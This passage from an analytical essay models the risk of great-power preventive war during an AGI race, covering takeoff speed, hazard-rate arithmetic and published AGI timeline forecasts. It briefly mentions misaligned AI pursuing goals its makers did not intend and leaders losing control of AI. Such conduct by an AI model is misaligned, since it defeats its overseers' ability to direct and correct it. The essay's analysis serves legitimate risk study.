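The model assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This gap is serious for AGI because an attack that destroyed a rival's data centres but left its engineers and designs intact might delay the rival by only a year or two. The attacker would then face the same decline in relative power and a much angrier rival. If leaders expect that, war is worth less to them than the formula implies.

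The model also treats the shift as fixed, although the two sides could bargain over its source. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals take compensating territory. With AI, the rising state might share the technology or slow down, but its rival would have to check that it was keeping its word. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so verification would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable.

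Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make its promises believable. A promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what the country could gain by using its new power, and AGI might make those gains enormous. It might also weaken the penalties, since a financial loss that would hurt today could be trivial after rapid economic growth. They add that a state's aims can change, a possibility that Fearon's model excludes by assumption. A rival might believe that today's American leaders mean no harm and still worry about their successors, or about how overwhelming power would change the current ones.

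Powell also describes a government that fights because victory would improve its chance of staying in office, even though the country would do better from a settlement. Another route to war he describes requires no shift in power. If deterring a rival costs a great deal every year, a state may prefer to try to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He worried that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI arms race with no end in sight could put similar pressure on leaders, though Eisenhower did not attack even as he saw the American lead shrinking.

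Better information doesn't always prevent war. In Powell's example, Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. This counts against Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a more transparent race would be safer. Transparency should prevent wars that begin from a false alarm, but if one state really is about to dominate the other, transparency could remove the doubt that was keeping the peace.

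### Which beliefs about AGI are dangerous

Burdette and Demelash studied preventive war over AGI directly. They asked what the approach of AGI would mean for politics, leaving aside whether it is technically close, and used a framework of variables that affect how strongly states feel pressure to attack. They ranked a war to keep a monopoly on AGI as more likely than a war to prevent such a monopoly. The same ranking appears in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study that covers preventive military action more broadly.

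The simple model gives one possible reason for that ranking. Suppose a state with a monopoly on AGI has a 0.8 chance of winning a war, while a state trying to stop a rival from gaining that monopoly has a 0.3 chance. With c = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the state with the monopoly goes to war if it expects to lose 0.05 in a year, while the other state does so only if it expects to lose 0.106. A strong state expects to do well in a war, so its rival has to concede more to satisfy it. The state with the monopoly may also expect less harm from a war if it believes that AGI would protect it from retaliation.

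According to the newsletter Import AI, the study finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter also describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling policymakers how much AI could change the world is the obvious thing to do but may also give them a reason to attack.

The commitment problem gives leaders a reason to attack only if they are fairly confident of losing a lot of power within a short time. Believing that AGI is powerful is not enough. The simple model depends only on the expected loss, so a 20% chance of losing 0.30 next year counts as a loss of 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.083. With the same illustrative values, leaders would attack only if they put the chance of that loss above 28%. They would also have to expect the loss to last. Patell and Guest note that an adversary who expects to catch up later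 needs reassurance only until then.

These beliefs can differ from what governments are doing. Private companies do most frontier AI development in the United States, but a rival may not distinguish between the companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

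Reaching the necessary confidence would be hard. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. It also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a state trying to stop its rival by force would have to choose between a conventional attack that would probably fail and a nuclear attack that would bring c close to 0.9.

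Governments can try to raise the threshold. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups their options into three strategies that correspond fairly closely to parts of the model. Hardening or hiding AGI facilities makes an attack less likely to succeed. Threatening retaliation increases the harm an attacker can expect. Reassuring the state that is falling behind, for example by sharing technology, makes peace worth more to it. Threats work less well against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. A state that feels threatened might therefore turn to covert attacks well before it considered open war.

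### Racing when everyone shares the disaster

A large c is the main thing that prevents war in the simple model. It would be natural to expect the danger of AGI itself to restrain a race in the same way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. Two states are racing to deploy an AGI worth V to them. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. The payoffs are:

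Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys AGI once leading is better than following. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the threshold for deploying is V = I / ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the disaster, D. With illustrative values of I = 1, π = 0.5 and S = 0, a state deploys once V passes 2. But its expected payoff from deploying is positive only if V passes 12 when D is 10, or 102 when D is 100. Tan calls the gap between the deployment threshold and this break-even point the suicide region. States in it deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss from doing so, and the gap widens as the disaster gets worse.

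In a nuclear standoff, Tan takes π as the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. A state that waits survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. The threshold for striking is V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π, which is again 12 or 102 with the same numbers. The threshold rises with D, so a state must stand to gain more before it attacks if the war would be more destructive, as in the usual logic of deterrence.

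The two cases differ only because Tan makes different assumptions about what happens to a state that waits. In the AGI race, he assumes that the rival deploys anyway, so waiting gives no protection from the disaster, whereas in the nuclear case he assumes that the rival holds back for fear of retaliation. If a state were sure that its rival was about to launch, and that the result would be equally ruinous whoever went first, D would cancel in the nuclear case too. If two states could rely on each other not to deploy AGI, the prospect of a worse disaster would restrain them. Tan defends his assumption about AGI by arguing that the race is already under way, so each state should expect the other to continue.

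The result also depends on the winner getting almost all of the value. If the follower gets 40% of it, the illustrative threshold rises from 2 to 10, and if the follower gets half, neither state has any reason to go first. Tan therefore suggests agreements to share the gains, along with liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system. A third assumption is that both states are equally likely to build a safe AGI. If each thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, the risk of disaster affects the calculation again, but it gives both more reason to hurry.

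Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find more room for restraint. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and the AGI is more dangerous if that country chose the faster pace. When the perceived harms of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still race. The prospect of disaster affects a country's decision in this model because that decision changes how likely disaster is. In Tan's model, at the point of deployment, someone will deploy and the danger is the same whoever does. Which model fits better probably depends on whether leaders still think they can change how the race goes.

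Tan's game does not model war, since its states can deploy AGI or wait but can't attack each other. It is still relevant to the commitment problem. If a leading state won't slow down even for its own safety, its rival has little reason to trust a promise to slow down for the rival's benefit.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) does include attacks. It starts with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

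Repetition makes things worse, which is surprising because the threat of future punishment often helps players cooperate. One possible explanation comes from Fearon, who compares states facing a large first-strike advantage to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't protect either of them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. If a wonder weapon could eliminate a state, the threat of later punishment wouldn't deter its rival from using one.

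Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation. Like Abraham and colleagues, he therefore disagrees with Tan about whether a shared danger can restrain rivals. His basic result is about sabotage, so using it to estimate a rate of war also requires estimating how often sabotage leads to large-scale fighting.

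### From a threshold to a yearly rate

If beliefs and costs are fixed, each of these models predicts either that a state will attack or that it won't. Estimating the risk of war during the window requires a rate, such as 5% a year, which has to come from an outsider's uncertainty about what leaders believe, what they think a war would cost and what their intelligence services tell them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leaders of a declining state expect to lose 0.30 in a year, and a 20% chance that they expect a war to have c = 0.2 rather than 0.9. With δ = 0.9 and the rising state making the demands, they attack only if they believe both. The probability of that is 2% if the two beliefs are independent, and 10% if leaders who expect the loss always expect c = 0.2 as well. The beliefs are probably most likely to occur together in a state with a monopoly on AGI, which might think both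 that it could disarm its rivals now and that it would lose a great deal once they caught up.

Even then, the 2% could apply once to the whole four-year window or separately to each year. If leaders form their views once and keep them, it applies once, and the excess hazard is only about 0.02. If new intelligence or new leaders mean those views are effectively formed afresh each year, it applies four times, and the excess hazard is about 0.08. The illustrative window has an excess hazard of 0.16. If preventive war were the only source of that excess, the chance of such a war within the four years would have to be 15%, which seems hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely.

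There is little evidence from which to estimate these beliefs. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely and have the espionage capability to do so well. It also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. These doubts would keep the expected loss low for now, but a striking demonstration could quickly dispel them.

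History is of limited help in estimating this effect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a statistical test of the theory needs a measure of how leaders expected power to shift, while ordinary data record only the power that states had. Even a good measure of past expectations would be a limited guide to AGI, because it would come from changes, such as industrial growth and rearmament, that were slower and that leaders understood much better.

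## How takeoff speed changes the risk

A fast AI takeoff may make war more likely, because a state that could accept a large loss of power over ten years might go to war if it expected the same loss in one. But a fast takeoff could also lower the risk, because it might leave fewer dangerous years and would give a frightened rival less time to notice what was happening, decide to attack and do so. People who accept all three effects can still disagree about whether a faster takeoff makes war more likely overall.

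### Why the risk can peak at a middle speed

The excess hazard of a transition window is its extra height times its length. Speed adds another factor, because a rival can start a preventive war only if it acts before the window closes:

Excess hazard = extra height × length × chance of reacting in time

The simplest assumption is that, if the rival could react immediately, a takeoff would raise the yearly rate of war in proportion to how much power shifts each year. If a takeoff lasts one year instead of four, power shifts four times as fast, so the increase in the rate is four times as large but lasts a quarter as long, and the two effects cancel exactly. Speed would then matter only through the time the rival has to react, and a faster takeoff would always be safer because it leaves less of that time.

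Concessions change this, because a rising state can often satisfy its rival if power shifts gradually. A very slow takeoff may therefore add no risk. One way to represent this is to subtract a fixed amount from the extra height, making it 0.24/L − 0.02 for a window of L years. These illustrative numbers give an extra 4% a year for a four-year window, as before, and nothing for a window of 12 years. Suppose also that a rival needs a year on average to react, and that its chance of reacting within L years is 1 − exp(−L).

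| Length of window | Extra height (per year) | Chance of reacting in time | Excess hazard | Chance of war by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 22% | 0.052 | 25.3% |
| 1 year | 22% | 63% | 0.139 | 31.6% |
| 2 years | 10% | 86% | 0.173 | 33.8% |
| 4 years | 4% | 98% | 0.157 | 32.8% |
| 8 years | 1% | almost 100% | 0.080 | 27.4% |
| 12 years | 0% | almost 100% | 0 | 21.3% |

In this model, the risk of war is highest when takeoff lasts about 2.4 years. During a three-month takeoff, the rival has a strong motive to attack but usually runs out of time. Its motive is weak in an eight-year takeoff, even though it has plenty of time. The risk varies by only about two percentage points for takeoffs of one to four years, so the model gives little reason to prefer one speed in that range to another.

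The most dangerous window length depends on how quickly the rival reacts. If the rival needs three months on average, the most dangerous window lasts just under a year, and the chance of war by the end of 2050 reaches 36.6%. If it needs three years, the most dangerous window lasts just under four years, and the chance is 30.1%. Preparing to react quickly therefore makes fast takeoffs more dangerous in this model. IAPS says contingency war plans might appeal to someone who wants states to be able to stop each other's AI projects, because leaders who suddenly decide to act would have better options. Such plans would also shorten the reaction time.

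The low risk from a fast takeoff depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. One is that the window closes when the takeoff ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that an explosion of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. For example, a leading military power that expected others to develop effective missile defences might feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage. Building such defences would probably take longer than inventing them. If a one-year takeoff led to an extra 4% risk of war in each of eight years, and the rival had ample time to react, the illustrative chance of war by the end of 2050 would be 42.9%.

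The other assumption is that someone has to decide to start the war. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market crash in which automated trading drove prices down within minutes. Automated military systems could respond to each other so quickly that they do great harm before anyone understands what is happening. Such a war is more likely when people have less time to make decisions. If such accidents added 0.10 to the cumulative hazard of a three-month takeoff, the chance of war would rise from 25.3% to 32.4%, almost as high as for a four-year window.

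Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that a race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time in a crisis, which might tempt some states to let AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They think weaker states that are losing ground would be most tempted, and a fast takeoff would probably put more states in that position.

### The case that fast takeoff is safer

On the most optimistic view, a fast takeoff would settle the contest before a war could start. If the stronger of two rivals built AGI first and improved it very quickly, it would gain a decisive and permanent lead that the weaker state could do little to prevent. If the weaker state were about to build AGI first, the stronger one might want to attack, but the weaker state's nuclear weapons would deter it. The United States faced a comparable choice as the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons. Some prominent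 people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured a preventive attack, but American leaders did not order one.

This case for speed relies on a short window, a low chance of reacting in time and a low rate of war afterwards. Nuclear deterrence supports it less than it seems to, because fear of retaliation would discourage preventive war in a slow takeoff too. But in a fast takeoff, one side would know far more than the other about what its AI could do, and it would have good reason to keep the details secret. On Fearon's account, such secrecy can lead to war.

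By the same reasoning, a slow takeoff could either raise or lower the risk of war. Several states would have AGI of roughly similar ability, and a narrow lead gives states less reason to attack. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races to improve weapons lead to war less often than races to build more of them, because a breakthrough can change which state is ahead at any time. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, suggest that new weapons such as drone swarms may help attackers at first, then help defenders once both sides have enough to cover the gaps in their defences. But hidden AI intrusions would make agreements hard to enforce. States might damage each other in many small ways that are difficult to detect, and one of these incidents could escalate.

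Oscar Delaney's article for IAPS argues that a takeoff of intermediate speed is the most likely to provoke China. If takeoff is faster, American superintelligence may take China by surprise, and if it is slower, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. A takeoff over months to years probably gives China the time and the motive to respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still cause an unexpected jump, though Delaney thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. In a slow takeoff, China might also expect to catch up by stealing the leading models, although it might have too little computing power to make full use of them.

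A response could fall short of war, since the options Delaney lists range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear detonations. He expects China to start near the mild end, which would show the United States where China's limits are and leave time to negotiate. A takeoff lasting a few months could remove this advantage, because by the time China had tried a cyberattack and seen it fail, only the drastic options might still work. So although a faster takeoff can make a response less likely, it can also make any response more violent.

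Delaney estimates some of the relevant probabilities, though not separately for each takeoff speed. He puts about 70% on China expecting to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he puts about 60% on it taking action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it takes such action, he puts about 60% on the United States backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen, and a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. The 17% isn't a probability of war, because the United States might keep building AI in better-protected data centres, but it suggests that someone with Delaney's views should take the risk of escalation seriously.

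How long a rival has to react also depends on when its leaders start to believe a takeoff is happening. Rendall and colleagues argue that disbelief would hold back preventive war until an intelligence explosion became visible. Suppose a takeoff lasts two years but the rival's leaders dismiss it for the first 18 months. That leaves them six months and lowers their chance of reacting in time from 86% to 39%. If nothing else changes, the chance of war by the end of 2050 falls from 33.8% to 27.3%. Rendall and colleagues don't recommend complacency, because it may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of the AI.

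Expecting a fast takeoff can also raise the risk of war. According to RAND research quoted by Import AI, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. A rival government that expects a three-month takeoff might attack before it begins. It would then have more time to react than the table allows, and the risk would fall less for fast takeoffs.

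### Is the long wait for AGI the danger?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how quickly to reach AGI. Kreps mainly proposes shortening the wait before AGI, which she considers the most dangerous period, rather than the takeoff that follows. A short wait and a fast takeoff often go together, since AI that automates research would speed up both, but a long wait could also end in a sudden takeoff.

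Kreps bases her argument on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how one state's defensive preparations can frighten others who can't tell them from preparations to attack. AI makes this worse because rival states have nothing like missiles to count. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could eventually help by simulating how each side would interpret moves such as a blockade or sanctions.

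Brundage draws a different lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after a long period in which they developed the idea of mutually assured destruction, built diplomatic and military contacts, and agreed on ways to reassure each other. But AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Leaders might think the point of no return was very close and feel they had to strike even with incomplete information.

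The disagreement is partly about whether time makes the world safer. Suppose, for illustration, that uncertainty about AI adds 0.04 to the annual hazard of war. If states learn nothing, waiting 15 years adds 0.60 to the cumulative hazard and waiting five years adds only 0.20, which favours Kreps. If states learn enough to halve the extra risk every two years, 15 years add 0.115 and five years add 0.095, so hurrying reduces the risk very little. If hurrying also prevents the learning, the short wait adds 0.20 and the long one adds 0.115, so the short wait is more dangerous.

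Kreps could reply that learning requires openness, which a slow, secretive race might never allow. She assumes moderate transparency, enough for governments to follow test results and the scale of training runs. She suggests that states could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor energy use, which would let a developer show restraint without revealing everything. But she accepts that a state may be at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret. The editors of the collection think much depends on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, a faster race would shorten the dangerous period but make each year of it more dangerous.

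Kreps and Brundage also expected AGI at very different times. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, little time remains before AGI, so hurrying could remove only a little risk and would still leave less time to prepare for takeoff.

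### Models that branch on speed

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that countries make no agreement to prevent dangerous AI development, and divides the future by whether AI progress continues or stalls. If AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows. Countries that are behind then attack if they see or predict that they are about to lose everything. If they don't attack in time, the leader either gains a decisive advantage or loses control of its AI.

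In this model, rapid progress leads to war only if rivals can recognise it soon enough, a condition that Rendall and colleagues and IAPS also emphasise. Transparency could therefore cause a war in this case too, by confirming rivals' well-founded fears.

If progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, the model makes fewer predictions, because access to the best AI no longer determines almost everything. It instead includes the risks that middle powers could lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automated much of their economies, and that mass manipulation could threaten democracies. None of this gives a rate of war, but in the window model, a stall might mean either no window or a long one with a slightly raised rate.

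A scenario tree from 2023 has more branches and assigns them probabilities. It assumes that a catastrophe related to AGI has happened, then splits by how intense the competition was, whether takeoff was fast or slow, whether one AI system became dominant, and whether that system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Intense competition, in which companies or states tried to win at all costs for more than a year, has a probability of 60%. Takeoff is fast in half of those cases, but in only 30% of the cases with mild competition.

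| Competition and takeoff | Share of catastrophes | One dominant system | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, fast | 30% | 60% | 74% |
| Intense, slow | 30% | 30% | 63.5% |
| Mild, fast | 12% | 75% | 66.3% |
| Mild, slow | 28% | 50% | 52.5% |

Together, these branches give one dominant system in 64% of the fast cases and 40% of the slow ones. One system dominates if it becomes unbeatable before the runner-up reaches AGI. The tree's estimate of the median historical gap between the leading system and the next is about nine months, so a takeoff shorter than that would tend to leave one dominant system. A single dominant system would mainly affect the rate of great-power war after the window, which should be close to zero if one state controls that system.

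The tree doesn't show whether fast takeoff is more dangerous than slow takeoff. Fast takeoff accounts for 42% of the tree's catastrophes, but the comparison also depends on how likely fast takeoff was. If that chance was 20%, catastrophe is almost three times as likely after a fast takeoff as after a slow one. If it was 60%, catastrophe is about half as likely after a fast takeoff as after a slow one. The catastrophes also include engineered pandemics and loss of control, so even a clear result would not show how takeoff speed affects the risk of war.

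*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) applies the hazard-rate method to a related problem, the risk that a state builds nuclear weapons without anyone detecting it. With limited AI, the cumulative hazard over ten years is about 0.17, a probability of 16%. With transformative AI, and states that take advantage of favourable moments, it is 1.44, or 76%. Heavy investment in detectors reduces the hazard by about 64% in a middle scenario but by only 37.5% with transformative AI. When the technology for evading detection improves quickly enough, measures such as export controls become a better investment than detectors. A similar problem could affect attempts to monitor a rival's AI, which would make fast takeoffs harder to notice in time.

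The risk in every fast-takeoff scenario depends on how much of its lead the first state keeps. A model from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence compares rival blocs on how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap between them grows irreversibly. In some simulations the most advanced AI directly speeds up further AI progress, while in others revenue from widespread use of AI funds more investment. A lead based on investment would probably grow more slowly and be easier to see, giving a rival more time to react.

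### What is known about takeoff speed

Takeoff would be very fast if AI systems improved themselves in a tight loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the mathematics of the most extreme cases. Many earlier models assume that capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to Aʳ. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is any larger, capability becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects capability to become literally infinite, but a model with a singularity implies an extremely abrupt takeoff.

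Ord's main objection is that improvements take time. He defines the generation time as the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. If the generation time stays above some minimum, only a finite number of improvements can happen before any given date, so there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many improvements to fit into a finite period.

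The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, progress accelerates until the fourth doubling, after three years and nine months, and then settles at four doublings a year, which still increases speed sixteenfold every year.

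Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops are quick, such as AI rewriting the software that guides its own work, but each covers only a small part of AI research. Improving how a model is trained takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up from a human pace to a much faster exponential, then level off as it approached some limit. His default case is growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

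Acceleration matters for war because it widens the capability gap between states. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader but six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Ord warns that a wider gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But if both states eventually reach the same limit, the gap closes within six months of the leader getting there, unless the leader has used the time to stop its rival. The shift in power could then be very large but brief, and a rival confident of catching up would have less reason to start a war.

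A large gap in AI capability might also produce a much smaller gap in military power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even an intelligence explosion might not give the leader a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

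Recent measurements show AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research at the American developer Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much its model, Claude, contributes to this work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on over 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. To produce the index, AI models rated the degree of automation in about 15,000 tasks sampled from company records.

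The speed of progress depends on more than the share of work that AI leads. If AI completed 26% of a chain of tasks instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole chain would be only 1.35 times as fast. Collaboration with AI on the other tasks could raise that figure, and waiting for experiments could lower it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

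Other figures show quick progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. In an experiment at difficult points in real research projects, Claude chose a next step at least as good as a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI has to reproduce the results of published research. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had essentially solved the test.

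These trends make a takeoff over decades look less likely, but they don't yet show whether one would last months or several years. Ord shows that data from a limited period cannot reveal whether growth will eventually explode. For example, monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and continues in that pattern never reaches a singularity, even though it might look like it is approaching one. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would provide more direct evidence of how fast a takeoff could be.

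Outsiders currently see much less than that. The testing organisation METR received extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. A foreign government would need espionage to see the same material, and might still be unable to tell whether it had months or years to respond.

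## Combining war risk with uncertain arrival dates

Most of the calculations so far fix AGI's arrival date. When the date is unknown, the law of total probability still applies, with one branch for each possible date and one for the case where AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the period.

Let T again be the arrival date and H the end of the forecast period, both in years from the end of 2026. Write f(T) for the way the probability is spread over dates, so that AGI has a chance f(T) dT of arriving in a short interval dT. The total is:

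P(war by H) = ∫ f(T) × P(war by H | T) dT + P(not by H) × P(war by H | not by H)

The integral runs from T = 0 to T = H. Together, f(T) and the chance that AGI does not arrive by H form the timeline distribution. The formula treats the arrival date as independent of war, although a war could delay AGI.

A computer can do the same sum by simulation, which makes it easier to include other unknowns:

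1. Draw an arrival date from the timeline distribution, or "not by then".
2. Draw a takeoff speed, using odds that fit that date.
3. Build the hazard curve for that history, with a baseline rate and a window whose height and length depend on the speed.
4. Add up the hazard to the end of the period and convert it to a probability with 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard).
5. Repeat thousands of times and average the probabilities.

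In the illustrative example, a history with AGI in 2034 has a 33.0% chance of war by the end of 2050, and a history without AGI has a 21.3% chance. If 40% of histories have AGI in 2034, averaging the chance of war across 10,000 simulated histories will typically give a result within about 0.06 percentage points of the exact answer. A cruder simulation would also randomly decide whether war breaks out in each history, then count the wars. Its typical error would be about 0.44 points, and it would need roughly 60 times as many histories to be as accurate.

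The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a simulation model to forecast AI milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 each author chose distributions for the model's inputs, ran the model with three methods of dating the Automated Coder, and gave each method a weight. Brendan Halstead thought the results were too confident. He reweighted the simulated histories so that the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 fell from 70% to 60%. He also capped each takeoff at a length drawn from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of histories he set a minimum of six months, to allow for bottlenecks that the model might leave out. Someone modelling the risk of war could attach a hazard curve to each of these histories.

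### What the published timelines say

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

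These dates apply only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, which has an estimated 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. It is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and reaches 50% around 2058 if arrivals are spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A rival government might feel threatened well before then by a system that its developer kept for internal use or that cost twenty times as much as a person. Panelists could also take a while to agree that AGI exists. LEAP's dates are therefore probably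 somewhat late for a model of war, even if the panel is right about the technology.

The forecasting site Metaculus has much earlier dates. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. One of the question's four conditions involves robotics, so an AI that could do only digital work wouldn't qualify, however capable it was.

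The writer Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

| Forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP experts, including the 20% chance that it doesn't | about 2042 | about 2058 | after 2065 |
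| General AI on Metaculus | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |

These forecasts have moved both earlier and later. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 the median was 2033, two years later than the forecast a year before. FutureSearch found that several well-known forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone it tracked who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

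The newest forecasts are shorter still. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, less than three months after the previous ones. They attribute a speedup of about 1.7 times to AI itself. Even their most aggressive August distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

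The forecasters now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, at 35% to 65% before 2028. As part of their method, they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those histories is February 2027, though it moves later if the histories must also match the slower progress of May 2026. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

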